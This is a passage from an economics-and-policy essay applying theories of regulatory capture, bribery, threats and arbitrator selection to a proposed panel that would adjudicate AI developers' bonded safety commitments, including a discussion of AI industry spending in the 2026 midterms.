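The other test concerned the year each state began to license occupations such as barbering, since a licence keeps competitors out. Larger occupations have more votes, and occupations concentrated in cities find it easier to organise, so both should have won licences earlier. Nine estimates were significant and in the predicted direction, but more than half of the estimates were not significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust". Veterinarians fit the theory well. They had an unusually well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and got their licences later in states where livestock was plentiful.

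Both sets of results also have innocent explanations. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that states with long rail hauls may have been thinly populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people. States may also have licensed an occupation early because many residents used it and needed protection from incompetent practitioners.

Both tests concerned the laws that legislatures pass, not decisions about whether a company had broken a rule. They are therefore better evidence of how a legislature might set up an adjudicator than of how the adjudicator would vote.

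### Why the industry gets less than everything

Stigler said little about how much the winning group can expect to get. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned the theory into mathematics and concluded that a politically minded regulator will stop short of giving an industry all it wants. In the simplest version, the regulator tries to maximise a political majority, M:

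M = n·f − (N − n)·h

N is the number of potential voters, and n is the number who gain from the regulation. Someone who gains will support the regulator with probability f, and someone who loses will oppose the regulator with probability h.

Suppose 50,000 people gain from a weak AI safety panel, and 80% of them would support the politician responsible. Another 100 million people each lose a little, and one in 10,000 of them would oppose that politician. The politician gains 40,000 supporters and 10,000 opponents. If a scandal led one in 1,000 of the losers to object, there would be 100,000 opponents, and weakening the panel would be a political mistake. A small group can therefore beat a much larger one, but only if nearly everyone in the larger group stays passive.

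Peltzman then considers a regulator who sets an industry's price. Support now depends on the price, p, which consumers want to be low, and on the industry's profit, π, which producers want to be high. The regulator does best where

∂M/∂π = −(∂M/∂p) ÷ (dπ/dp).

The left side is the support that one more dollar of profit would bring. The right side is the support that the regulator could win instead by cutting the price just enough to cost the industry a dollar. If the two were unequal, the regulator could gain support by changing the price. Since profit wins support and a high price loses it, the equation can hold only if dπ/dp is positive, so the industry would earn more at a higher price. The regulator has therefore set the price below the one that would maximise profit.

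A made-up example shows why. Suppose the industry's profit is p × (100 − p), where p is the price, so profit peaks at 2,500 when the price is 50. Each unit of profit wins the regulator one vote, and each unit of price loses 20, so the regulator's majority at that price is 1,500. Lowering the price to 40 reduces profit by 100, which loses 100 votes, but the lower price wins back 200. The majority rises to 1,600, its maximum. Near the profit peak, a price cut reduces profit very little and still pleases customers.

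The panel cannot compromise like this over a verdict, because it must take the whole bond or none of it, but the people who design the panel can compromise when they set its rules and resources. A legislature could set a bond large enough to reassure voters and then give the panel too few staff to investigate, or a standard of proof that accusers could rarely meet. A similar compromise may have happened in California and New York, where the final AI laws carry much lower maximum fines than earlier versions did. Peltzman's model would predict a law that survives with weaker penalties, although legislators may have had their own doubts about the higher fines.

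The model also predicts that regulation will lean towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in expansions. If that holds for AI, a slump in the industry would put a strict panel at risk. A regulator also gains by bringing part of the losing side into the winning coalition. Hospitals and businesses that rely on a developer's AI model, for example, might lobby alongside the developer, even though broken safety commitments put them at risk like everyone else.

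### Competition between pressure groups

Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, concentrates on the contest between the groups rather than on how Peltzman's regulator weighs them up. The outcome depends on each group's size, how efficiently it produces pressure, how much influence extra pressure brings, and the deadweight cost of the favour, which is the part of the losers' loss that nobody gains.

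Suppose a false acquittal is worth $7.4 billion to a developer but costs everybody else $20 billion, because people misuse the model and do damage that benefits no one. The difference, $12.6 billion, is the deadweight cost. Becker argues that a higher deadweight cost discourages the group that receives a favour from seeking it and encourages those who pay for it to resist. On this view, the competition for favours that helps the powerful can also lead governments to correct market failures, since wasteful policies meet more opposition.

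The most harmful false acquittals might not provoke the most resistance, because people resist only the losses they can see, and the public might learn that the panel had been wrong only after an accident. There is also some evidence against the part of the model in which pressure from one group changes in response to pressure from another. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando studied the pressure that groups applied over additions to the US list of endangered species. The groups responded to the costs and benefits at stake, but the results did not support the hypothesis that they also responded to each other's pressure. A developer's lobbying might therefore meet no counter-campaign, even if the public had plenty to lose.

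Rival developers are the most likely to organise against a favourable verdict. If three of them shared even a fifth of the $17.5 billion that a breach finding costs the accused company, each would gain more than $1 billion, a far stronger motive than $74. But they may one day appear before the same panel, and a strict precedent could cost them their own bonds.

### Where the premises fail

Few people dispute that the state's power is valuable to companies. The other two premises are less secure. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economic theory the most promising available, but called it "so spongy" that it could accommodate almost any observation. Its defenders can explain favours to an industry of a few companies by saying that small groups organise easily, and favours to an industry of thousands by saying that it has many votes. Posner knew of only three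 studies that had tested the theory, two by Stigler and one on tariffs, and thought that only Stigler's study of trucks clearly supported it. Other researchers had chosen industries that already looked like good examples, which made their case studies weak evidence about regulation in general.

Posner also questioned how much being small helps a group. Ten companies paying $1,000 each raise $10,000, and so do 10,000 companies paying $1 each. Likewise, 100 million people giving 50 cents each could raise $50 million for an AI safety campaign. But someone would have to build the organisation that asked them, and would bear most of the cost of starting it. Being small also doesn't guarantee success. American carmakers were few, and their large workforce gave them votes as well, but they failed to stop the government from imposing safety and emissions rules.

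The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained such defeats in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who benefits from a policy and who bears the burden. When a policy benefits a few people and burdens many, the result is what Wilson called client politics, and it looks much as Stigler expected. A policy that benefits many and burdens a few can still pass if a skilled advocate uses a scandal or a crisis to rouse the public, which Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. The campaigner Ralph Nader was that advocate in the fight over car safety. In 1966 the head of General Motors had to apologise at a Senate hearing because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader, and Congress passed a car safety law later that year.

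A breach finding against an AI developer would follow the same pattern, with one company bearing the cost and the public benefiting. Wilson's cases suggest that the public can win such a contest, but most of them are about passing laws, when an advocate needs to hold attention for a few months. An adjudicator needs support for much longer. Posner describes how legislators create an agency while a problem interests them, then no longer have time to supervise it as other problems arise. The panel's original supporters may have moved on by the time it hears its first case, while each developer will still have $1 billion at stake.

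Deregulation in the 1970s posed a different problem for the theory, because organised groups lost favours they already had. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Peltzman describes watching one such reform fail and then succeed. In 1970 and 1971 he served on a government committee that wanted more competition within and between the railway and trucking industries. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railways and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain from it but did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan failed.

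In 1975 Ford, now president, told an adviser to make the same reform the top priority. Within five years the government had enacted every item on the committee's old agenda. Peltzman argues that the old system had become too expensive to keep. High inflation made falling prices politically valuable, and Congress was paying billions of dollars to cover the losses of a railway the government had taken over. His explanation can be reconciled with a theory in which politicians weigh supporters against opponents, but only in hindsight. *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks* concludes that the interest-group account explains the deregulation of air cargo and rail, where the industries wanted it, but not that of passenger airlines or trucking.

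Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal rule-making for three years under President Obama, goes further in the same collection and calls Stigler's general claim false. One of his counterexamples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, which carmakers strenuously opposed and officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein adds that when industries do use threats or promises, it is mostly to prevent regulation. That limits Stigler's theory as an account of where rules come from, but it gives no reason to think the panel would be safe from such pressure, since a developer on trial would also be trying to stop the use of public power.

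Peltzman observes that industries often fight the creation of a regulator and lose, but usually play a prominent part in what it does once it exists. A developer that failed to prevent the creation of the panel could still hope to influence it later.

### The 2026 elections and quieter decisions

AI companies and investors tried to influence the November 2026 midterm elections, so those elections are a recent test of the premise that politicians supply what organised groups pay for. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. By the end of September, AI interest groups had put tens of millions of dollars into the elections, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Terpstra, 2026).

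The AI and cryptocurrency industries' election spending had poor results. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts their combined spending at $250 million. They backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the following morning, spending $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. These figures do not separate AI money from cryptocurrency money, but the AI groups' own results were also poor. Their largest bet of the general election failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Even before the vote, a backlash from both parties' supporters had forced the groups to change tactics, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

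So money does not reliably buy elections when voters care about the subject, but these results do not show that it buys nothing. Democrats won control of Congress, and some of the Republicans would probably have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Most of the races the two industries entered were in safe seats, and White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives them no credit for those wins because their candidates were always going to win. But a donor can back a certain winner to gain goodwill, and that winner may later vote on a regulator's budget. The sums were also small relative to the stakes, since the whole $250 million is less than the $400 million value of better odds of keeping a single bond.

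The elections are weaker evidence than they first appear that a scattered public can defeat an organised industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the backlash to anger about data centres. People who live beside a planned data centre can see what they stand to lose, and they have neighbours with the same complaint. A false acquittal creates no such local group with a visible loss.

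*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, suggests that business influence is greatest when the public is paying little attention. The book compares disputes over corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Culpepper found that managers' organisations usually got the rules they wanted while public interest was low, partly because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise. Managers found it harder to get their way on executive pay, which angered voters and received wide press coverage.

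A hearing over a $1 billion bond would be as public as a dispute about executive pay. Other decisions would get much less public attention, such as a change to the panel's budget or its staff's decision not to investigate a complaint. If Culpepper's finding carries over to AI, we can infer little from the industry's failure in a highly publicized election about how it would fare in those decisions. There is less evidence about them because fewer people are watching. For example, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump in private against a federal standards body, but nobody has shown that his advice caused the plan to fail.

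### From legislators to judges

Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler made little effort to distinguish legislators from the officials who apply their laws. The distinction matters for the panel, whose five members do not run for office and have no use for campaign money. They also write no rules, so they cannot fix prices or keep out competitors. They can supply only a verdict, and a developer that wanted a favourable one would need to offer them something for themselves, such as a future job. Peltzman left such rewards out of his model but noted that a more general version might include them.

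The theory does apply directly to California's Attorney General, who is elected and already has power over AI safety commitments. The Attorney General decides whether to sue under the state's AI law, so campaign spending could affect whether a case reaches a judge.

Peltzman assumed that voters would hold politicians responsible for how their appointees perform. That may work for a commission that sets electricity prices, because customers receive a bill every month. It works badly for a panel that might decide one case in ten years, on evidence it cannot fully publish. Voters would have little information with which to judge the panel, while developers would follow every appointment closely.

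Posner thought that courts resist political pressure better than specialised agencies do. Many judges stay on the court until they retire, so they need not please a future employer. They hear all kinds of cases, and their procedures limit how parties can approach them. Legislators do not review their work every year when setting their budgets. Most of this protection depends on how a body is set up. If the panel heard only AI cases, relied on an annual grant and appointed members for short terms, it would resemble an agency. The range of cases is probably the hardest feature to copy. AI developers would have strong reason to campaign over who sits on a five-member panel that judges only them, and have little reason to campaign over the choice of a judge who will spend most of the year on other cases.

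Political pressure is therefore most likely to reach the panel through the people who appoint it, fund it and write its mandate. Suppose five developers have each posted a $1 billion bond, and each has a 10% chance of losing it over the next few years. If cutting the panel's staff would halve that chance, the cut would save each developer an expected $50 million. Any one of them could pay for a $30 million lobbying campaign alone and still profit. Olson called this kind of group "privileged", because its members don't have to be persuaded to share the cost. The public might lose the same $250 million that the five developers gained, but spread over 100 million people, that is only $2.50 each.

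Influence over the panel's design also lasts longer than influence over a judge, because a weak mandate helps every developer in every case, while a friendly judge helps in one case at a time and may be outvoted. Legislators could, for instance, require proof that a company broke its commitment deliberately, or deny the panel the power to demand documents. Five honest judges applying those rules correctly might then acquit a developer that had broken its commitment, and an investigator who looked only for improper contact with the judges would find nothing.

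Stigler thought appeals to conscience would not stop a railway commission from serving the railways. Reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the industry. Changing the panel's political support could mean fixing its budget for many years, before anyone knows which developers will come before it, and publishing the reasons whenever its staff decline to investigate.

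It could also mean giving somebody a large stake on the public's side. A permanent advocate, whose job was to argue for a breach finding and defend the panel's budget, would spare 100 million people from having to organise. A reward for informants would work more directly. An employee who stood to receive 5% of a forfeited bond would have $50 million at stake instead of $74. The reward would also create a strong motive to make a false accusation, so the panel would need to check an informant's evidence as carefully as the developer's.

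## Bargains and threats between developer and adjudicator

The developer might pay to silence an employee who could earn $50 million by reporting a breach. It might do the same with the panel's investigators and judges. Economists' standard model of such bargains shows how large a reward must be for reporting to pay as much as staying quiet.

Jean Tirole set out the model in a 1986 article on hierarchies and bureaucracies. Laffont and Tirole applied it to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, revised 1991). The model has three parties. A principal sets the rules but cannot observe the facts. A supervisor investigates and sometimes finds hard evidence, which it can show or hide but cannot forge. An agent is under investigation and would pay the supervisor to hide the evidence. In Laffont and Tirole's version, Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the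 supervisor and a monopoly is the agent.

### The price of an honest report

In a simplified example of the bargain, a water company needs either $80 million or $100 million a year to supply a city, depending on its technology. The company knows which, but Congress does not. Congress has to keep the water running, so without evidence it must pay $100 million, and a low-cost company keeps the extra $20 million. If the agency proves that costs are low, Congress will pay only $80 million. A low-cost company therefore has a reason to pay the agency up to $20 million to stay silent. A high-cost company has no such reason, because it would lose nothing if the agency proved its costs.

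A secret favour is usually worth less to the official than it costs the company. Both sides risk prosecution, and an official would generally rather have cash than the same amount spent on entertainment. In Laffont and Tirole's notation, giving the agency $1 of value costs the company $(1 + λ), so each dollar the company spends is worth k = 1/(1 + λ) to the agency. The company would spend at most its stake, S, which means that the best favour it can offer is worth kS. Let R be the extra income the agency gets for producing the evidence. Honest reporting pays at least as well as silence when

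R ≥ k × S.

If half the value of a favour survives concealment, the agency in the example needs a reward of $10 million.

Congress can also reduce the reward by reducing the stake. It could reimburse part of the company's actual costs instead of paying a fixed sum, which would leave a low-cost company with a smaller windfall but also less reason to avoid waste. Laffont and Tirole expect governments to accept some of this inefficiency to make bribery less tempting. In their main model nobody pays a bribe, because Congress sets the terms so that bribery is never worthwhile. The risk of capture can still be expensive for the public, which bears the cost of the rewards and the weaker incentives.

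### A reward of $185 million

For the panel, the principal is the legislature that created it, the agent is the developer, and the supervisor is an investigator who finds a test result proving a breach. The developer's stake is $18.5 billion, counting both the bond and the fall in the company's value. Suppose that only 1% of a favour's value survives concealment, so that the developer must spend $100 to give the investigator something worth $1. The condition becomes

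R ≥ 0.01 × $18.5 billion = $185 million.

This assumes that the evidence would decide the case by itself. If hiding it only cut the chance of a breach finding from 60% to 20%, hiding it would be worth $7.4 billion to the developer, and the investigator would need $74 million. A $50 million reward for an informant would be too small whether or not the evidence was decisive. If it was decisive, the reward would be enough only if k were below about 0.27%.

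Since a smaller bond would barely reduce the stake, the panel's designers have two options left, lowering k or making the developer win over several people instead of one.

The panel could lower k by making favours harder to deliver and less enjoyable to receive, for example by auditing its members' finances and recording every contact with a developer. If such rules brought k down to 0.01%, a reward of $1.85 million would be enough. The 1% figure is an assumption, and k may differ between favours. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) argues that the cost of colluding depends on the size of the stake and on how the parties feel about risk. Hiding $185 million is probably harder than hiding an expensive dinner, which would make k lower for the largest favours.

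Having five judges also helps, but less in close cases. If all five would vote for a breach, the developer has to change three votes. It could spend about $6.2 billion on each, so each judge would need a reward of about $62 million to stay honest. If the vote would be three to two, the developer has to change only one vote and can spend the whole $18.5 billion on that judge. The judges are therefore most vulnerable in close cases, which a vaguely worded commitment is likely to produce.

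### Rewards can produce false findings

Offering a judge $185 million for a breach finding would be reckless. In the model, an agency that has found nothing can only say so, but a real judge could read an ambiguous test harshly, declare a breach that never happened and collect the money. The judge could also demand payment from an innocent developer in exchange for not doing this. If a false finding had a 50% chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to be at least $185 million to remove the incentive, and few judges could pay that.

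Rewards are safer when they are given only for evidence that others can check, such as a dated test record that matches copies held elsewhere. The judges should get the same pay however they vote. They would then have no financial reward to offset a bribe, so the panel would have to rely on a low k and on publishing enough of the evidence to make a perverse acquittal obvious.

The panel should also reward investigators for evidence that clears a developer. Laffont and Tirole extend their model to include environmental campaigners who want the monopoly to produce less. Congress would allow more production if it saw proof that the monopoly's costs were high, so the campaigners would like the agency to hide that proof. A low-cost monopoly, in contrast, wants the agency to hide proof that its costs are low. The two pressures add up instead of cancelling out, because Congress must guard against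 both. In the panel's case, a rival might pay an investigator to hide a corrected test score that cleared the accused developer. If the rival stood to gain $1.2 billion, the investigator would need a reward of about $12 million to disclose the score. The danger is smaller here, though, because the accused developer will usually have its own copy.

Several of the model's other assumptions fit the panel less well. Laffont and Tirole treat Congress as wholly devoted to the public good, which they admit is an oversimplification. They also treat the agency's chance of finding evidence as fixed by its budget, so the company cannot pay the agency to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add that possibility and find that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Investigating a frontier developer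 may be slow and expensive, so the panel probably could not ignore such bargains. An investigator who never asks for the test records has no evidence to conceal, so a bargain would leave little trace. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing a list of minimum checks for every case.

The model also assumes that both sides keep their bargain, although no court would enforce it. This may be one reason to pay with a future job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a company shows it keeps its side by openly hiring lenient regulators.

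### Threats in place of payments

A developer can influence an honest judge by making an honest verdict painful, without offering anything. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models officials who want to be re-elected. They choose good policies in all circumstances if nobody harasses them, but in only some once pressure groups can harass them. Even an honest and able official may then choose a bad policy. In an interview with Di Tella, ProMarket lists smear campaigns and costly litigation among the methods this research covers. A judge might also fear that a powerful developer would quietly end his or her career in the industry.

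Adding threats changes the condition for honest reporting. If H is the harm that a judge or investigator expects to suffer for an honest finding, then the reward must satisfy

R ≥ (k × S) + H.

Rules that make bribery impossible reduce k to zero but leave H unchanged. Threats also make bribes cheaper. An investigator with a reward of $10 million for reporting evidence would normally refuse a $3 million bribe, but might accept it if reporting also meant $8 million of harm. *Plata o Plomo?* (Spanish for "silver or lead"), by Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), studies bribes and threats together.

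A threat can cost far less than a bribe because the developer has to carry it out only if the judge defies it. Suppose a lawsuit would cost the developer $5 million and the judge $2 million in legal fees and lost income. If one judge in ten defied the threat, the developer would spend an average of $500,000 per case. If the judge gained only 1% of what the developer spent on a bribe (k = 1%), a benefit of $2 million would cost the developer $200 million, which it would have to pay every time a judge agreed. A lawsuit is also legal, so the developer doesn't have to conceal it.

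However, the threat to sue has to be believable. Suing a judge who has already voted to find a breach will not recover the bond, so a developer that expects no more cases might not bother. A developer that expects to face the panel again could sue as a warning to the next judge.

Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that, to make good policies more likely, the public should make officials harder to pressure and public office more rewarding. They add that a rational public may choose to ignore bad press about a politician's personal life. The panel could apply the first idea by requiring developers who dispute a verdict to appeal against the panel, and by paying the legal costs of any judge whom a developer sued personally. Higher pay would give judges a reason to put up with harassment only if they kept the job by working honestly, which depends on who controls their fees and reappointment.

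Legal immunity would protect judges more fully, but it could also shelter a judge who took a bribe. Dal Bó and colleagues use their model to examine this kind of protection for politicians. They also find that threats make public office less attractive to able people. Threats could therefore weaken the panel before it heard any cases, if the best-qualified candidates declined to serve. A reasonable compromise would be to protect judges from civil suits over their verdicts while leaving prosecutors free to charge them with corruption.

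### Separate investigators

Another defence is to divide the work so that no single official can hide everything. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can limit the damage each can do. In their model the regulators propose the corrupt bargains, and competition between them makes these bargains easier for the government to prevent.

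Suppose one investigator examines the developer's test results and another examines its staff messages, and neither knows what the other has found. If the messages contain nothing incriminating, hiding the test results is worth $18.5 billion to the developer. If the messages are damning, hiding the test results only weakens the case, which might be worth $2 billion. An investigator who wants a deal the developer will accept either way can ask it to spend at most $2 billion. At a k of 1%, that favour is worth $20 million to the investigator, so a reward of that size would be enough to keep the investigator honest.

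The result holds only if regulators make what Laffont and Martimort call "safe" offers, which the company will accept whatever its situation. An investigator willing to gamble could ask for the full $18.5 billion and, if the developer refused, still hand in the evidence and collect the reward. Because the investigator would lose nothing by gambling, the necessary reward would go back up to $185 million. The panel could make the gamble risky by rewarding developers that report such approaches. Separation would also give less protection if the developer made the offers itself and knew what each investigator had found, because it could concentrate its money on the only investigator with evidence.

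The developer's chance of success also depends on how the officials' powers are combined. Suppose each of two investigators has a 20% chance of giving in to the developer, independently of the other. If either can send a case to the judges, the developer succeeds only when both give in, a 4% chance. If both must approve, it succeeds when at least one gives in, a 36% chance. California's arrangement has the weakness of the second design because of the Attorney General's veto. New York, with two enforcers, is a little closer to the first.

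Separation also has drawbacks. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that using two regulators instead of one reduces what the company gains from its private information but makes the outcome less efficient. A developer might have to answer the same questions twice, and two investigators who could each start a case would bring more mistaken cases.

### A public-interest group with full access

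The second investigator can come from outside the government. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose giving a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator sees, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute. They call this tripartism. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction on workplace safety by letting elected union representatives accompany inspectors and question them afterwards.

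The proposal responds to a dilemma about cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the dilemma with an example by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a company and an agency each choose how to handle sulphur pollution.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | 100 tons removed; company pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; company pays $4 million |
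| **Company evades** | 50 tons removed; company pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; company pays $3 million |

The company saves $1 million by evading, whether or not the agency is strict, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whether or not the company evades. But if both follow these incentives, 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million, which is worse for both than cooperating. They can avoid this outcome if they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish the other's bad behaviour next time.

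Repeated dealings also make corruption easier, since they give each side time to learn whether it can trust the other with a secret. A study of 96 Australian agencies by Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite found that cooperative enforcement was more common where an agency oversaw few companies in a single industry, its inspectors kept meeting the same companies, and many of the inspectors had worked in that industry. This pattern is what one would expect if cooperation had developed, but it also fits capture. An AI panel would probably have all three features. Rotating its staff would make corruption harder, but also make it harder to build the trust that might lead a developer to report a borderline test result early.

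Ayres and Braithwaite describe one form of capture as beneficial. An agency that cares somewhat about a company's costs will not take advantage of a cooperative company, so both may move from the worst shared outcome to the best. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would not be capture, because the public gains. Capture is harmful when the agency stays flexible while the company evades the rules.

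Tripartism makes this harmful kind more expensive. If any one of N groups can bring a case, the company has to win over all of them as well as the agency. If each costs L to win over, the total cost is

(N + 1) × L.

With $18.5 billion at stake, one group might not be enough to deter a bargain. If winning over each body cost $2 billion, the panel and one group would cost only $4 billion, and it would take nine groups to make the bargain unprofitable. But Ayres and Braithwaite also point out that some campaigners can't be bought, and ask what company would be foolish enough to offer Ralph Nader a bribe. If even one group refused, the developer would have wasted whatever it had spent on the others.

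A developer can capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that outsiders should be able to compete for the group's role. If its leaders are captured, members can vote them out or start a new group, and the company would then have to pay again. This works only if members and rival groups can see what the leaders agreed to. The panel could not show the records of a biological-weapons test to everybody who wanted to check. It might have to admit only a few people with security clearance, and their rivals would struggle to tell whether the developer had paid for their silence. The groups might also share funders and staff, as critics say many AI evaluators do, and adding more groups would then bring less protection than the formula implies.

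The group would also need money. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that legal rights are of little use to a group that cannot afford technical and legal help, and they suggest that the state pay for that help. For an AI group, this would include the computing power to repeat a developer's tests. The group would also need protection from lawsuits, because legal costs that a government agency would barely notice could bankrupt a small charity.

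Extra groups can also do harm. In Laffont and Tirole's model, better-organised campaigners always leave the public worse off, because they can influence the agency only by paying it to hide information. The economists note that the result may reverse if such groups bring new information and check the agency's work. Access to the evidence is therefore the most important of the three rights.

A group with full access might still pursue a developer that had kept its promise. Ayres and Braithwaite think exclusion causes much of this zeal, since a group that cannot tell whether a company is cooperating does best by attacking it either way. Scholz found some evidence against their view. Across 34 American states, workplace-safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite object that the study measured involvement by the number of complaints, which is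 very different from taking part in negotiations, and that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. They describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. It would be prudent to let the group bring a case and see the evidence, but not vote on the verdict.

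## Who picks, pays and reappoints the adjudicator

A developer that helps choose its judges may not need to bribe or threaten them. Suppose there are ten candidates for a seat on the panel and the case is ambiguous. One candidate has a 5% chance of voting to find a breach, the next has a 15% chance, and so on up to 95%, so the average is 50%. The developer and the lawyer arguing that a breach occurred may each strike four names, and a random draw then fills the seat from those left. If only the developer knows the candidates' views, it will strike the four strictest while its opponent strikes four at random. The chosen judge will then have, on average, a 30% chance of voting to find a breach.

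If the panel fills all five seats this way and the judges vote independently, the chance of a breach finding falls from 50% to about 16%. With $18.5 billion at stake, that drop is worth about $6.2 billion to the developer, even though no judge has changed a vote. If both sides had known the candidates, they would have struck four names from each end of the list, and the average would have stayed at 50%.

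Selection can also change how judges vote. Judges who want more work will notice which colleagues keep getting it, and may become more lenient without anyone asking them.

### Striking names in securities arbitration

American investors usually have to take disputes with their brokers to arbitration, where a private judge makes a binding decision. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, runs the system. A computer draws a list of arbitrators at random, each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case. Arbitrators earn money only for the cases they hear.

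Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. To measure each arbitrator's leaning, they compared the share of claimed damages that arbitrators awarded in similar cases. They adjusted for the allegations, the financial product, the case's complexity, the adviser's record, the place and the year. Because many arbitrators had decided only a few cases, they shrank the estimates to allow for chance. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

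The economists also had the original lists of names for 536 cases. Arbitrators who tended to give below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average awards. Both kinds of arbitrator were on the same random list, so differences between cases are unlikely to explain the gap.

The industry's advantage seems to come from information. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators, while most customers go through arbitration only once. Customers who hired specialist lawyers got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 points higher than those of arbitrators in cases where the customer had no lawyer. Strikes were unlimited until 2007, when FINRA limited each side to four per list. The industry's advantage then fell by more than half.

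Comparing arbitrators with each other cannot show whether all of them have become too lenient. Egan and colleagues therefore built a model of an arbitrator who wants work but also wants to be fair. The arbitrator's expected payoff is

U = P(a) × (F − θ × |a − b|).

Here a is the share of the claim that the arbitrator awards, b is the share the arbitrator thinks is fair, F is the fee, and P(a) is the chance of getting the case. θ (theta) measures how much the arbitrator dislikes departing from a fair award. The economists set F at $1,200 and θ at $10,000, so each percentage point of departure bothers the arbitrator as much as losing $100.

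Suppose an arbitrator is paid $1,200 per case and thinks a 60% award is fair. A reputation for awarding 60% gives her a 10% chance of being selected, while a reputation for awarding 55%, which is more lenient to the industry, gives her an 18% chance. If making an award she considers unfair is as bad for her as losing $500, being fair is worth 10% of $1,200, or $120, and being lenient is worth 18% of $700, or $126. Doubling the fee to $2,400 raises these values to $240 and $342. Higher pay strengthens the incentive to be lenient because it makes selection more valuable.

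On average, customers receive 53% of what they claim. Egan and colleagues estimate that this would rise to 61% if neither side had any say in choosing the arbitrator, a difference of about $60,000 per case. About 60% of the loss comes from the firms' skill at striking names, and 40% from arbitrators becoming more lenient toward firms to be chosen. A single customer who knew the arbitrators as well as the firm did could strike names equally well, but would still face a lenient pool. Unlike the evidence from the random lists, the $60,000 figure depends on their model, and its benchmark is what arbitrators themselves think fair, which may not be the right award.

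Reforms intended to help customers can therefore hurt them. In the model, doubling arbitrators' fees lowers the average award by 6 points, and so does raising the number of strikes from four to six. Lengthening the list from 10 names to 15 raises the average award by 3.7 points. FINRA introduced both the longer lists and the extra strikes in 2017, and the model predicts a net loss of 0.7 points for customers. If customers knew as much as firms, the average award would be about 60%. Awards would also vary much less than under random assignment, because the two sides would strike the most extreme arbitrators.

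The panel's judges might need high pay to withstand bribes and threats, but high pay would do harm if developers helped to choose them. Letting each side strike names from the list of candidates would be fair only if someone on the public's side knew the candidates as well as the developer did. A developer could study their articles, speeches and former employers, and the panel would decide too few cases for outsiders to detect the resulting bias. A permanent public advocate might know the candidates as well as the developer, but without one a random draw is safer.

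### Employers who return to the same arbitrator

A repeat player is a party that appears before the same adjudicators many times while its opponents appear once. In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, Colvin (2011) looked for the advantage this gives employers in 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007 under procedures written by employers. Arbitrators decided 1,213 of the cases, and employees won 21.4% of those, even though Colvin counted any award of damages as a win.

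Employees won less often, and received less, against employers with several cases. They also did worse on average when the arbitrator had more than one case with the same employer. In those pairings employees won 12% of the time, according to *Arbitration Favors Repeat Player* (2016), a summary of Colvin's results. The average award was $7,451, compared with $27,039 in other pairings.

Arbitrators may have been favoring their regular customers, but repeat players may also be better at settling cases they expect to lose. Suppose two employers each face 100 claims, and the arbitrators are equally fair to both. In 40 of each employer's claims the employee would have an 80% chance of winning at a hearing, and in the other 60 a 10% chance. An inexperienced employer settles 20 strong claims and 30 weak ones, so employees win 19 of the remaining 50, or 38%. An experienced employer settles 30 strong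 claims and 20 weak ones, so employees win only 12 of the remaining 50, or 24%. Settlements could have had a large effect on Colvin's results, because 59% of the cases ended in one. Large employers may also have better lawyers and more expertise, which Colvin accepts as a possible explanation for their general advantage.

Neither explanation accounts as easily for the extra effect of meeting the same arbitrator again. But employers with the most cases are the most likely to meet an arbitrator twice, so this effect may partly reflect the employer's experience. *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* found that employees did worse against the most frequent repeat players, but that a repeated pairing made no difference. The evidence that arbitrators favour employers who might hire them again is therefore mixed. Securities arbitration provides better evidence that selection matters, because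 researchers there could compare arbitrators competing for the same case.

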